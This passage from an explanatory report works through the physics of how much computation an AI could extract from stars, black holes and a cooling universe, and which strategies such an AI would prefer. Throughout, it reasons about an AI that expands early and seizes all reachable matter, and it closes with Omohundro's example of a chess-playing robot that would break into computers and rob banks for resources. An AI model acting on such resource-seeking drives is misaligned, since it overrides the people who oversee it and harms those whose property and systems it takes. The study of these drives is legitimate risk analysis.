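The rate is in bits erased per second, L is the star's power in watts, T⋆ is its surface temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant. For the Sun, everything before the last bracket comes to 9.2 × 10⁴⁵ bits per second. The Earth's distance from the Sun, one astronomical unit (au), is 215 times the Sun's radius, so the bracket is 13.7 for a sphere with a radius of 1 au. The table applies the formula to spheres with radii from 0.1 to 1,000 au.

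| Radius | Temperature | Bits erased per second | Bits erased per second per square metre | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 au | 1,245 kelvins | 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 au | 394 kelvins | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.5 × 10²³ | 17 minutes |
| 10 au | 124 kelvins | 4.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.5 × 10²² | 2.8 hours |
| 100 au | 39 kelvins | 1.35 × 10⁴⁸ | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 28 hours |
| 1,000 au | 12 kelvins | 4.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 12 days |

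The sphere at 100 au has 10,000 times the area of the one at 1 au but computes less than eleven times as fast. Better chips would help far more than a larger sphere. At ten erasures per operation, Wright's sphere at 1 au could perform about 10⁴⁶ operations per second, ten million times as many as data centres full of Rubin chips could perform with the same power.

The formula gives an upper limit and relies on some ideal equipment. Wright assumes that the sphere uses optical circulators, which let light in through one opening and send returning light out through another. These stop the sphere from shining back on the star. He also repeats the calculation for a more ordinary heat engine, which wastes some energy when it runs at full power. At 1 au this lowers the rate by only about a fifth, to 1.0 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second.

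### Where to put the matter

If the shell has the same thickness at any size, its mass grows in proportion to its area, and the computing rate of a large sphere grows only as the fourth root of its mass. Doubling the rate therefore takes 16 times the mass, since doubling the mass adds only about 19%. The same scaling would apply to any irreversible machine that had fixed power and needed more radiator.

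An AI with too little matter to surround the star can catch more light by moving its satellites inwards. At 0.1 au a satellite receives a hundred times as much light as at 1 au. The satellite is hotter there, so each erasure takes about three times as much energy, but it still erases 27 times as many bits per second. By Wright's formula, a lone satellite would do best at 1.8 times the Sun's radius from the Sun's centre. Its temperature there would be about 4,300 kelvins, well above the melting point of tungsten, so in practice how close it could orbit would depend on how much heat its parts can stand.

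Wright concludes that the best use of matter is generally a small, hot sphere. An AI following his advice would put its first satellites as close to the star as they could survive. It would add more at that distance until they began to shade one another, then build outwards. Chips like today's rarely operate above 100°C, so they would have to stay further out. A complete sphere would be that hot at about 1.1 au.

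Satellites on random orbits shade each other long before they block all the starlight. If their total area equals that of a complete shell, they catch only 63% of the light. Wright finds that such a swarm computes fastest at about 70% of the radius of a shell with the same area. There it catches nearly nine tenths of the light and computes at roughly three quarters of the shell's rate.

### Shells inside shells

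Robert Bradbury proposed a more elaborate design, the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. It consists of several Dyson spheres, one inside another, each running on the waste heat of the sphere inside it. The design sounds efficient because it uses the same energy several times.

Wright shows that a computer at the Landauer limit gains nothing from a second sphere. The inner sphere raises the entropy of the light part of the way, and the outer sphere can raise it only by what remains. Suppose the AI has a sphere at 1 au and adds another at 0.1 au. The inner sphere erases 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ bits per second, and the outer one slows from 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ to 9.3 × 10⁴⁶. The total is unchanged, but the AI has used more matter. With the more ordinary heat engines, the two spheres together would compute about 18% more slowly than the outer one alone.

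The result changes if each operation takes a fixed amount of energy, whatever the temperature. The amount of computation then depends on how much work the spheres can extract, and each sphere can extract some from the same flow of energy. Wright calculates that five spheres, at temperatures from 1,000 kelvins down to 10, could together do 3.56 times as much work per second as the star's power output. A single sphere can't exceed that output. Present chips are closer to this case, because they use millions of times the Landauer limit and cooling them doesn't reduce their energy use much. A Matrioshka brain might therefore suit an AI with mediocre hardware better than one with ideal hardware.

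The outer spheres would be very large, however, with the coldest of the five having a radius of about 1,550 au. The two hottest, with radii of 0.16 and 1.7 au, would supply 1.53 of the 3.56, so an AI that found matter hard to get would probably build only those two.

### When a cold sphere makes sense

Other researchers expect Dyson spheres to be very cold. Wright cites one of them, the astronomer Brian Lacki, who argued in 2016 for extremely cold spheres because they get the most work from starlight. Wright and Lacki could both be right, because the best temperature depends on whether the AI is short of matter, starlight or time.

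An AI with plenty of matter and only one star should build outwards. It can't get more energy from the Sun, but each joule of sunlight erases about eleven times as many bits at 100 au as at 1 au. The background radiation of space limits how cold the sphere can get. A sphere at 4 kelvins, slightly warmer than the background, would have a radius of about 9,700 au, or 0.15 light-years. It would have 94 million times the area of the sphere at 1 au but compute only about a hundred times as fast, even ignoring the heat it absorbed from the background.

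Whether matter is plentiful depends on how thin the computers and radiators can be. The one-centimetre shell would require about one Earth mass at 1 au, but 10,000 Earth masses at 100 au. The Sun's planets together contain only about 450, mostly as hydrogen and helium. If the AI could make working computers and radiators a thousandth of a millimetre thick, one Earth mass would cover the sphere at 100 au, at about two grams per square metre, which is less than ordinary paper. Such an AI would have little reason to build its computers close to the Sun.

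An AI that could travel between stars could instead use the matter needed for one sphere at 100 au to build 10,000 spheres at 1 au, each around a different Sun-like star. Together, these would compute 10,000 times as fast as a single sphere at 1 au, while the sphere at 100 au would compute only eleven times as fast. The AI would therefore build a cold sphere only if other stars were difficult to reach or if it had already used all the stars it could reach.

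The value of expanding the computer depends on how long the AI plans to use it, because the AI has to gather the matter only once, while the star keeps supplying energy. If collecting an Earth mass takes a thousand years, expanding a sphere from 1 to 4 au would take another 15,000 years and about double its rate of computation. The Sun will shine much as it does now for several billion years, so the expansion would be well worth the wait for an AI that cared about its total computation, but not for one that needed an answer within a century.

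### If the computer is reversible

Wright mentions reversible computing only in a footnote. A reversible machine still has to get rid of the entropy from its errors, so his formula would give a limit on how many errors it can correct. If the machine erased one bit per million operations, the sphere at 1 au could perform up to 1.3 × 10⁵³ operations per second, provided it had enough hardware.

Extra hardware would be much more valuable if the computer were reversible. Under Hannah Earley's scaling law for reversible machines, doubling both the mass and the area of a complete sphere multiplies its rate by 1.54, compared with 1.19 for an irreversible one. Increasing both ten thousand times would multiply the rate by about 316 instead of eleven. The AI could also make its sphere faster by thickening it, without making signals travel further.

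Moving closer to the star would help a reversible satellite less than an irreversible one. A move from 1 au to 0.1 au would make the reversible satellite compute about 5.6 times as fast and the irreversible one 27 times as fast. These figures assume that the hardware steps equally fast at any temperature, as the scaling law does for a machine with a radiator. Heat would probably also cause more errors, so reversible computers might do better in cooler orbits.

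### Collisions and wear

A real Dyson sphere couldn't be a solid shell. Freeman Dyson called a shell "mechanically impossible" and had in mind a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits. Wright (2020) explains that one of the reasons is that nothing would keep the star at the centre. The gravity of a uniform shell cancels out everywhere inside it, so the shell doesn't pull on the star, and by Newton's laws the star exerts no overall pull on the shell. The pressure of the starlight on the shell also cancels out, so a small push would eventually make the two collide. The shell would also tend to buckle.

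Swarms are vulnerable to collisions because blocking light in every direction requires satellites to orbit at many different angles, and those orbits cross. At 1 au, satellites move at about 30 kilometres per second. A kilogram at that speed carries 450 million joules, roughly a hundred times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. Lacki's *Ground to Dust* (2025) distinguishes the time before a typical satellite is likely to be hit from the time it takes collisions to destroy the whole swarm. The swarm can be destroyed much sooner than the first time suggests, because each collision creates fragments that hit other satellites.

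According to *Dust to Dust* (2026), a swarm dense enough to block most of a star's light would destroy itself almost at once if it were unsteered and its orbits were random. A sparse swarm around a star like the Sun might last about a million years. Wright's small, hot spheres would be especially vulnerable because orbits are faster close to the star. A satellite at 0.1 au orbits in eleven and a half days, so a loss of control could ruin the swarm within weeks.

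An AI could probably prevent this by steering. In June 2025 about 25 researchers met at MIT to discuss computers built around stars and giant black holes. In *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) conclude that a swarm would have to steer continuously to avoid collisions. Small satellites might not need fuel to do this, because they could use the pressure of light on their panels and of heat from their radiators.

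Wear would also require constant repair, especially near a giant black hole, where Curtis and colleagues expect hot gas, ultraviolet light and X-rays to damage panels and radiators. In the harshest places, panels might wear away in less than a million years, though the timing is uncertain. Shields could take some of the damage, but they would block some light and need repair themselves. An AI planning for billions of years would therefore need a steady supply of spare parts or a way to recycle old ones.

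### One mind or many

Messages can't travel faster than light. Curtis and colleagues estimate a delay of about ten minutes across a swarm around a Sun-like star, and of days to several years across one around a giant black hole. A processor that takes a billion steps per second would take about a trillion steps while a signal crossed the sphere at 1 au. Curtis and colleagues suggest that these delays may matter more than total power in determining whether the swarm can act as one mind.

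Delays would hardly affect separate proof searches, or simulated minds that lived near the people they talked to. A single mind that needed all its knowledge for each thought would do better in a small group of computers close to the star, even though the group would catch less light. The workshop also considered sending energy to a few fast central computers with strong cooling, while the rest of the swarm did slower work where it collected its power.

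A large swarm would probably do most of its work locally and compare results only occasionally. Curtis and colleagues expect fast local systems to handle steering and routine work, while slower ones combine knowledge from the whole swarm. They compare this to current AI models made of many specialised parts, of which only a few work on each problem. Because satellites constantly change neighbours, each could pass its data to the satellite behind it, keeping the data in one place while the hardware moved past.

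Moving large amounts of data might require physically shipping it. The workshop report considers a swarm with a radius of 3.3 light-years around a black hole of ten million solar masses. One orbit takes about 30,000 years, but a courier carrying about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes) could still match a one-gigahertz radio link. The comparison seems to understate how much data radio and light could carry, because a swarm could use many beams at once. Even so, couriers might make sense for huge archives that nobody needed soon.

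Long delays could also let different parts of the AI develop different goals. Curtis and colleagues think a very large mind could stay unified if its design allowed for the delays, but would need to keep the same purpose for the tens of thousands of years it spent building the swarm. Otherwise it might become something like an ecosystem of minds that cooperate in some places and compete in others. Competing minds might each want more energy and matter than the original AI would have wanted, to keep up with the others. An AI that foresaw this might choose a smaller swarm and accept less computation.

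### Black holes and dust clouds as power sources

An AI could find brighter power sources than a star. Matter falling towards a black hole forms a hot disc that can turn roughly a tenth of the matter's mass into light, whereas fusing hydrogen releases 0.7%. Curtis and colleagues put the output of bright discs around giant black holes at 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁰ watts, or tens of billions to tens of trillions of Suns. Discs around black holes of ordinary stellar mass can reach 10³¹ to 10³⁴ watts, and an AI might use these before it reaches a giant black hole. It might also steer stars into a giant black hole to keep its disc bright.

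But a black hole doesn't reduce the radiator area needed for each watt. Around a bright black hole of a million solar masses, a swarm at 300 kelvins would have to orbit about three light-years out. A complete shell one centimetre thick at that distance would take about 40 billion Earth masses. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is so dim that a swarm could reach the same temperature at about 100 au, but the swarm would collect only a few thousand times the Sun's power. Black holes would therefore appeal most to an AI that had plenty of matter and wanted more energy from its fuel.

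Gregory Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues proposed getting both matter and power from an ageing star. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) explains that some ageing stars shed carbon-rich dust for thousands of years. An advanced civilization might turn this dust into a vast cloud of tiny computers powered by the star. Because the star would lift the matter into space, an AI might not need to take planets apart. But this phase is a brief part of a star's life, and the Sun won't reach it for billions of years, so an AI that wanted to start sooner would have to travel to another star.

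### Searches for waste heat

Astronomers search for Dyson spheres by looking for stars that give off too much infrared light, which could be waste heat. Project Hephaistos checked about five million stars and in 2024 named seven candidates, all small red stars, then added three more. *Project Hephaistos* III (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stars look ordinary and gives no clear explanation for the extra infrared. Distant galaxies behind the stars now seem the most likely source. *Project Hephaistos* IV (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports James Webb Space Telescope observations of two candidates, which showed that a galaxy almost directly behind each star was producing the infrared. Radio observations had already revealed a galaxy near a third. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett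 and colleagues, 2026) reports strong signs of the same problem in two more and weaker signs in another three. That study found no obvious contamination in the remaining two, but it also found none in the two that the Webb observations ruled out. *129 galaxies passées au crible pour traquer une civilisation extraterrestre* (Adrien, 2026) reports that a separate team looked for waste heat from whole civilizations in 129 galaxies. Even if all these searches found nothing, that would be weak evidence about what an AI would want, because there may be no such AI close enough to detect. A search for warm spheres could also miss an AI that used very cold or reversible computers, or one that had gathered its energy and was saving it for later.

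## Whether to compute now or wait for a colder universe

The universe's background radiation, now at 2.7 kelvins, cools as space expands. This lowers the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, for any computer that sheds its heat into space. An AI that saved its energy for a trillion years might therefore erase far more bits with it. Whether it should wait to compute depends on whether the background radiation is the only place it can put the entropy from erasing bits.

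### Dyson's plan for thinking for ever

*Time Without End* (Dyson, 1979) examines how long thinking beings could last in a universe that expands and cools forever. Dyson assumed that the same mind could exist in a colder form. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast but otherwise feel the same. Each thought then creates the same amount of entropy at any temperature, so the energy per thought is proportional to the temperature. The power is proportional to the temperature squared, because a colder mind also has fewer thoughts per second. A mind at 3 kelvins would think a hundredth as fast as one at 300 kelvins and use a ten-thousandth of the power.

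Slowing down alone isn't enough, because below a certain temperature a mind can't shed heat as fast as it produces it. Dyson proved that the maximum rate at which a radiator with a given number of electrons can shed heat falls with the cube of its temperature, which is faster than the mind's power use falls. For a society as complex as present humanity, with as many electrons as all life on Earth, he put the minimum temperature at about 10⁻²¹ kelvins.

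His solution was for the mind to hibernate, sleeping part of the time while its radiator keeps working. In his example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. The rate of thinking depends on the product of the two, so it falls as t^(−3/4), and the total amount of thought grows without limit as t^(1/4). The average power falls as t^(−9/8), fast enough to keep the total energy finite. A society like humanity could think for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a few hours, but ten times as much thought would take ten thousand times as long.

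Dyson also saw that a memory made of a fixed number of atoms would eventually fill up if it stored ordinary bits. He proposed storing data in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars moved apart, the angle could be measured to more decimal places, so the memory's capacity would grow with the logarithm of time.

### Why the total is probably finite

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If that continues, every observer has a horizon, a distance beyond which signals can never reach them. The horizon gives off extremely faint radiation at a constant temperature, which Sandberg and colleagues put at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and the sky can't get colder than that.

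In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman (2000) used this minimum temperature to argue against Dyson's plan. They pointed out that a mind colder than its surroundings needs a refrigerator, which uses energy. A mind at the minimum temperature uses a fixed amount of energy per thought, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite amount of thinking.

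They argued that the total would be finite even without the acceleration. Matter thins out as space expands, and any collecting machine's gravity has a limited reach, so no civilization can gather an unlimited supply of energy. A hibernating civilization needs an alarm clock, but a clock made of a finite number of particles will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. Reversible computing doesn't remove the limit either, because a machine with a finite memory has a finite number of states and must eventually erase something or repeat itself.

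According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson maintained that the core of his argument survives if the minds are analogue computers instead of digital ones, though his original plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Krauss and Starkman thought life could last for more than 10⁵⁰ years. An AI that wants as much computation as possible therefore has a very large but limited number of bits to erase, and has to decide when to erase them.

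### Black holes as heat sinks

Black holes offer temperatures far below that of the sky without a trillion-year wait. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, suggested using them in an email discussion. Dai (1997), in *the ultimate refrigerator*, noted that a black hole gives off Hawking radiation, a faint glow whose temperature is

T = ħc³/(8πGMk),

where M is the black hole's mass and G is the gravitational constant. For the mass of the Sun this comes to 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ kelvins (Dai gave the rounder figure of 10⁻⁸). At that temperature the Landauer limit is 5.9 × 10⁻³¹ joules, about 44 million times lower than at 2.7 kelvins. A computer in orbit could point its radiators at the black hole and insulate the sides that face the sky.

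In *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, Robin Hanson (1997) replied that this analysis confused free energy with negentropy, which he called "the real resource". Erasing a bit, he argued, uses one bit of negentropy at any temperature. He agreed that advanced civilizations would want black holes, but for a different reason. A black hole's entropy grows as the square of its mass, whereas in more familiar uses of matter entropy grows only in proportion to mass.

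A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass because its temperature is inversely proportional to its mass. Heat Q adds entropy Q/T to whatever absorbs it, so as the black hole gets heavier and colder, each extra kilogram that falls in adds more entropy than the one before. A black hole with the Sun's mass has an entropy of about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits, compared with roughly 10⁵⁸ for the Sun. A black hole ten times as heavy has a hundred times the entropy of a Sun-mass black hole, or ten times the total for ten separate ones.

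Each kilogram gathered in one place therefore adds more room for entropy than the last, whereas doubling all the resources of the computers in earlier sections at best doubled their output. An AI that could use this room would want to bring matter together from as far away as it could. But matter inside a black hole can no longer serve as a processor or memory, so the AI would have to keep enough outside to compute with.

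The greater difficulty, as Hanson noted, is that heat flows into a very cold object very slowly. Dai replied that a shell at 1 kelvin around a black hole of one solar mass could send 6.2 watts into it, enough to erase 6.5 × 10²³ bits per second. But at 1 kelvin, each joule erases only 2.7 times as many bits as it would under the present sky. The shell must be nearly as cold as the black hole to get most of the 44-million-fold saving. By Dai's formula, a shell at twice the Hawking temperature could erase only about 1,100 bits per second, which is too slow to be useful.

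Bigger black holes are colder, but the background radiation will eventually cool below their temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that even a black hole of a billion solar masses will become warmer than the background in about 520 billion years, if its mass stays the same.

Dai accepted that negentropy is what a civilization ultimately cares about, but he still regarded free energy as a real resource, because the negentropy obtainable from a large cold sink is the free energy divided by the sink's temperature. He added that if the universe keeps expanding, patient civilizations would do better to save their mass and energy until the universe cools than to turn them into black holes.

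### The case for waiting

Twenty years later, Sandberg and colleagues developed the same idea into an explanation for why we see no alien civilizations. They called it the aestivation hypothesis, after the biological term for dormancy during a hot season. Old civilizations may have spread widely, secured their matter and gone dormant until the universe is cold.

Once the universe's accelerating expansion dominates, the background temperature will halve roughly every 12 billion years. After a little over a trillion years, it will reach the temperature of the cosmological horizon, and waiting longer will gain nothing. A joule released as heat into space will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today. By this estimate, converting the Earth's mass into energy could erase more bits in the far future than converting all the mass in the observable universe could now.

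The computer's own heat limits this gain. A black sphere of radius r that uses P watts settles at a temperature of

T = (P/(4πσr²) + T₀⁴)^(1/4),

where T₀ is the temperature of the sky and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Sandberg and colleagues apply this to a civilization the size of a supercluster, a huge group of galaxy clusters, with a radius of 163 million light-years. In the far future, a single watt would keep it at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvins, where it could erase 3.8 × 10³³ bits per second.

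When a computer cools by radiating into empty space, its rate of erasure grows as P^(3/4), where P is its power. But the total number of bits it can erase with a fixed store of energy falls as P^(−1/4), because it runs hotter at higher power. Using a ten-thousandth of the power gives ten times as many erasures in total but takes ten thousand times as long. An AI with a deadline should therefore spread its energy evenly over the time it has. Doubling its total erasures with the same energy would take 16 times as long.

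Sandberg and colleagues describe three plans for using up the ordinary matter of a supercluster. The table's last column compares each plan with spending the same energy at 2.7 kelvins.

| Plan | Temperature (kelvins) | Power (watts) | Duration (years) | Bits erased | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons might decay | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 10³³ | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
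| Cool until heat no longer causes most errors | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| Run as cold as possible | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻⁷⁵ | about 10¹³⁰ | 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for the first plan, but the power, duration and temperature it lists yield 2.5 × 10⁹⁰, so the printed exponent is probably a mistake.

Only the third plan achieves the gain of 10³⁰, and it's hard to take seriously as engineering because the heat from a single erasure would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away. The second plan stops at 10⁻⁸ kelvins because below that temperature most errors come from quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over, so further cooling wouldn't make the memory more reliable. The second and third plans also need matter to last far longer than 10³⁴ years. Some theories predict that protons decay,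 though nobody has seen it happen. If they do, the AI would have to settle for something like the first plan.

If the AI can put its entropy only into the sky, a 360,000-fold gain is still a strong reason to save energy. The wait would also be much shorter, at a trillion years instead of the 10³³ years in the first plan. Sandberg and colleagues therefore see no point in using even a little energy early, when each joule allows so much less computation.

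### How much matter is within reach

An AI that waits for a colder universe would still have to collect its matter first, because expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Groups of galaxies that aren't bound to each other by gravity will be cut off within roughly 120 billion years, long before the universe reaches its lowest temperature. Sandberg and colleagues estimated how many kilograms a civilization could reach, depending on how fast its probes travel.

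| | One supercluster | Probes at 50% of light speed | Probes at 80% | Probes at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (light-years) | 330 million | 4.0 billion | 7.6 billion | 13 billion |
| Planets and other solid matter | 3.9 × 10⁴² | 7.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Stars | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁴⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Black holes | 8.3 × 10⁴³ | 1.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁴⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁸ |
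| Gas | 4.7 × 10⁴⁶ | 9.1 × 10⁴⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Dark matter | 2.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.6 × 10⁵¹ | 1.9 × 10⁵² |
| Total | 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁵¹ | 2.3 × 10⁵² |

Probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach 36 times as much mass as probes travelling at 50%. The kinds of matter the AI can use make an even bigger difference. Stars and planets make up less than 1% of the total mass, and dark matter makes up about 85%. Nobody knows what dark matter is made of, but Sandberg and colleagues think it might supply energy even if it couldn't be used to build a computer.

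Spreading from one supercluster to everything it could reach at 99% of light speed would multiply the AI's mass by about 69,000. Waiting gains more than that in all three plans, which is why Sandberg and colleagues rate waiting above expansion. But only the expansion is urgent, so an AI could expand first and then wait, and the two gains would multiply.

The AI could also bring distant matter home, but it would use up most of it as fuel. If its probes travelled out at close to the speed of light and sent matter back, 7.7% of the reachable mass would arrive, enough to multiply the mass of the home supercluster by about 2,700. If the AI couldn't use gas or dark matter as fuel, the gain would be at least a hundred times smaller. An AI that wanted to exploit the entropy of black holes would value the extra mass more than most AIs would, because a single black hole with 2,700 times the mass has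 about seven million times the entropy.

A typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime. If the AI will eventually be able to turn any matter into energy, it can let the stars shine, collect their light with Dyson spheres, and keep more than 99.9% of the mass for later. But if it can only get energy from matter by fusion, the stars are using up its fuel, and it would have a reason to put them out.

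### Erasing bits without the sky

Hanson still held to his 1997 objection in June 2014, before the aestivation paper appeared. In the email thread *for the fermi paradox fans*, Hanson (2014) argued that a civilization never has to use up energy, since energy is conserved, but that it can run short of free energy, a form of negentropy. In the same thread, Sandberg (2014) asked how anyone could reversibly put a bit into the background radiation. He suspected that preparing a store for future error correction would take more free energy now than in the far future, when the universe will be colder.

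Charles Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel set out the objection in full after the paper came out. They built a model universe in which the case for waiting works, to find where it goes wrong. The model has a memory that fills with errors, a machine that erases them, a bath that gets colder, and a store that supplies plenty of energy but can't absorb entropy. The erased bits can go only into the bath, so a civilization there does best to wait until the bath is cold.

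Real matter differs from that store. Suppose we have two blocks of rock, one at 400 kelvins and the other at 200, and that warming either by one kelvin takes 1,000 joules, which is roughly right for a kilogram. A heat engine running between the blocks can power an eraser that pumps entropy out of the memory and into the cooler block. No energy leaves, so both blocks end at 300 kelvins. The hot block loses 288 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 405. The difference of 118 is enough to erase up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ bits.

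This calculation doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky. In general, a store can absorb one erased bit for each bit of negentropy it has, at any time. For a reversible machine that erases 50 bits per 10¹⁵ operations, as in the earlier example of error correction, the two blocks could support about 2.5 × 10³⁸ operations.

Bennett and colleagues also reject the claim that cooling a computer below its surroundings must waste energy. A refrigerator uses negentropy to create a temperature difference, but an ideal one can recover that negentropy when the computer warms up again. If cold makes errors rarer, the AI can therefore refrigerate its memory now instead of waiting for the universe to cool.

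### What a colder sky adds

Once everything the AI controls has reached the same temperature, the sky is the only sink left, and waiting does pay. Suppose a block with heat capacity C starts at temperature T_R and cools until it matches the sky at temperature T. It gives up C(T_R − T) joules, and all of that energy ends up in the sky, including the part that first does work in the eraser. The sky's entropy rises by C(T_R − T)/T. Of that, C ln(T_R/T) came from the block itself, and the rest is room for erased bits. Dividing by k ln 2 gives the formula that Bennett and colleagues derive:

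N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

The table works this out for one of the blocks, starting at 300 kelvins.

| Temperature of the sky | T_R/T | Value of the bracket | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kelvins | 2 | 0.31 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 kelvins | 100 | 94.4 | 9.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.0003 kelvins | 1,000,000 | 999,985 | 1.0 × 10³² |

When the ratio is large, the number of erasures is almost proportional to it. If the sky's temperature falls by a factor of 10,000, the block can erase about 10,600 times as many bits.

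Bennett and colleagues compare a greedy civilization, which uses any temperature difference as soon as it appears, with a patient one, which waits for the sky to reach its final temperature. With the sky at 3 kelvins, the greedy civilization immediately erases 9.9 × 10²⁷ bits, which cools its block to 3 kelvins. It then uses each small temperature difference as the sky cools, but gains almost nothing more because the yield depends on the square of the difference. If it acted each time the sky became 1% colder, all later rounds down to 0.0003 kelvins would add only about 0.05% to the first. The patient civilization would erase 10³² bits.

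The greedy mistake is to let heat escape into the sky too early. Erasing bits inside a store avoids this because the energy stays there. The two blocks that ended at 300 kelvins still contain all their heat. If the AI insulates them until the sky cools to 0.0003 kelvins, it can use them to erase another 2.1 × 10³² bits. This brings its total to exactly what it would have been if it had waited until then to erase any bits, so it loses nothing by starting now.

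In this example, though, the early erasures are less than a ten-millionth of the total. Bennett and colleagues are right that an AI has no thermodynamic reason to sleep, but nearly all the erasing it could ever do may still come after the universe has cooled. It might compute steadily today and still save nearly all its energy for later, as a sleeping AI would.

### Why inert matter is worth having early

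The AI can put off the choice between erasing and waiting by building a large insulated box in empty space, as Bennett and colleagues suggest. The box traps some of the background radiation, and the AI can then pump entropy into it. Because the radiation can't escape into space, the AI keeps control of the entropy and can undo the transfer later if it needs to.

The box would have to be enormous to be very useful. A cubic kilometre of space contains only about 40 millionths of a joule of background radiation. By the time the radiation had absorbed about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ erased bits, its energy would have doubled and its temperature would have risen by 19%. A gram of hydrogen with its nuclear spins aligned could absorb 400,000 times as many bits. Larger boxes are more efficient because volume grows faster than wall area, but an AI would probably use its hot and cold matter first.

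The boxes would increase an AI's demand for matter, because their walls can be made of matter that has no free energy at all, even cold, inert dust. An AI would also have a reason to control matter that does have free energy, since matter left alone wastes it at least as badly as the greedy civilization does. A warm planet drifting through space loses its heat to today's sky without erasing any bits, and nobody can recover that heat. An AI that insulated the planet could save the heat until the universe was colder, when it could support far more computation.

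Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe gives a civilization an extra incentive to control as much of the universe as possible, including the parts already in equilibrium. Waiting is worthwhile only once the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up any disequilibrium within that matter. They also suggest, apparently as a joke, that such a civilization might store its mass as dark matter, which interacts so little that it would waste hardly any entropy.

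Both sides of the argument therefore imply that a computation-hungry AI would expand early and gather matter quickly, rather than wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to sleep once it has gathered the matter, while Bennett and colleagues expect it to compute as it goes.

### What remains in dispute

Sandberg and Ćirković partly anticipated the objection in *The Aestivation hypothesis*, a popular guide to their paper written before the rebuttal. They acknowledged that if nature contained pools of negentropy, advanced civilizations would be dumping their entropy there now and waiting would be pointless. They knew of no such pools, though they considered whether the smoothness of space might be one, because matter gains so much entropy by collapsing into black holes. But they saw no sign of anyone dumping matter into black holes on a vast scale.

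Bennett and colleagues think such pools are everywhere, because any two bodies at different temperatures form one. They seem clearly right about this. Sandberg told them they had summarised his team's argument fairly, but his team doesn't appear to have published a reply. One could still defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which civilizations stay active but save most of their energy.

Researchers also disagree about how much a slow start matters. Running slowly reduces losses to friction, but Bennett and colleagues point out that if errors occur at a steady rate over time, running too slowly also wastes negentropy, so the best speed lies in between. Hanson concluded in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a blog post on the rebuttal, that civilizations should run slowly but start as soon as possible, and that they would need to stay active anyway to watch for attackers. Friction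 is a weak reason to start early for an AI that expects to last 10³³ years, because an extra trillion years at the beginning would hardly change its best speed, but it is a much stronger reason for an AI that expects to last only a few trillion years.

The largest uncertainty is whether the far future offers the gains that both sides calculate. Bennett and colleagues treat the sky as an infinite heat bath, but a finite region contains a finite number of photons, and they admit that this might undermine both the original argument and their reply. They also leave open how well anything can be insulated for so long, and how slowly a computer would exchange heat with such thin radiation. Krauss and Starkman had argued that in many universes a computer would eventually stop receiving background photons and lose thermal contact with the sky. Sandberg and colleagues answer that radiation from the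 cosmic horizon prevents this in our universe.

That answer may not make the largest gain achievable. Krauss and Starkman note that an object radiates poorly when the wavelength of its heat is much larger than the object itself. At the horizon's temperature, the typical wavelength would be about 10²⁷ metres, several times the distance to the horizon, so no radiator could be big enough. At 10⁻⁸ kelvins, it would be about 290 kilometres, which is small for a machine built on an astronomical scale. A gain of a few hundred million is therefore much more plausible than one of 10³⁰, provided that the AI's matter lasts long enough.

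## How the AI's goals turn physical returns into demand for resources

An AI's goals determine whether it would want the computation that physics would let it get from another star. Since at least 2007, researchers have argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to gather resources. For an AI that wants to compute, this reason is strongest if value grows in proportion to computation. It is weaker if each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of value, and it may disappear if the AI wants only one answer.

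### Why most goals reward gathering resources

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. He argues that it would want computing power for its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors, which would give it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. He calls such tendencies "drives" and expects an AI to act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

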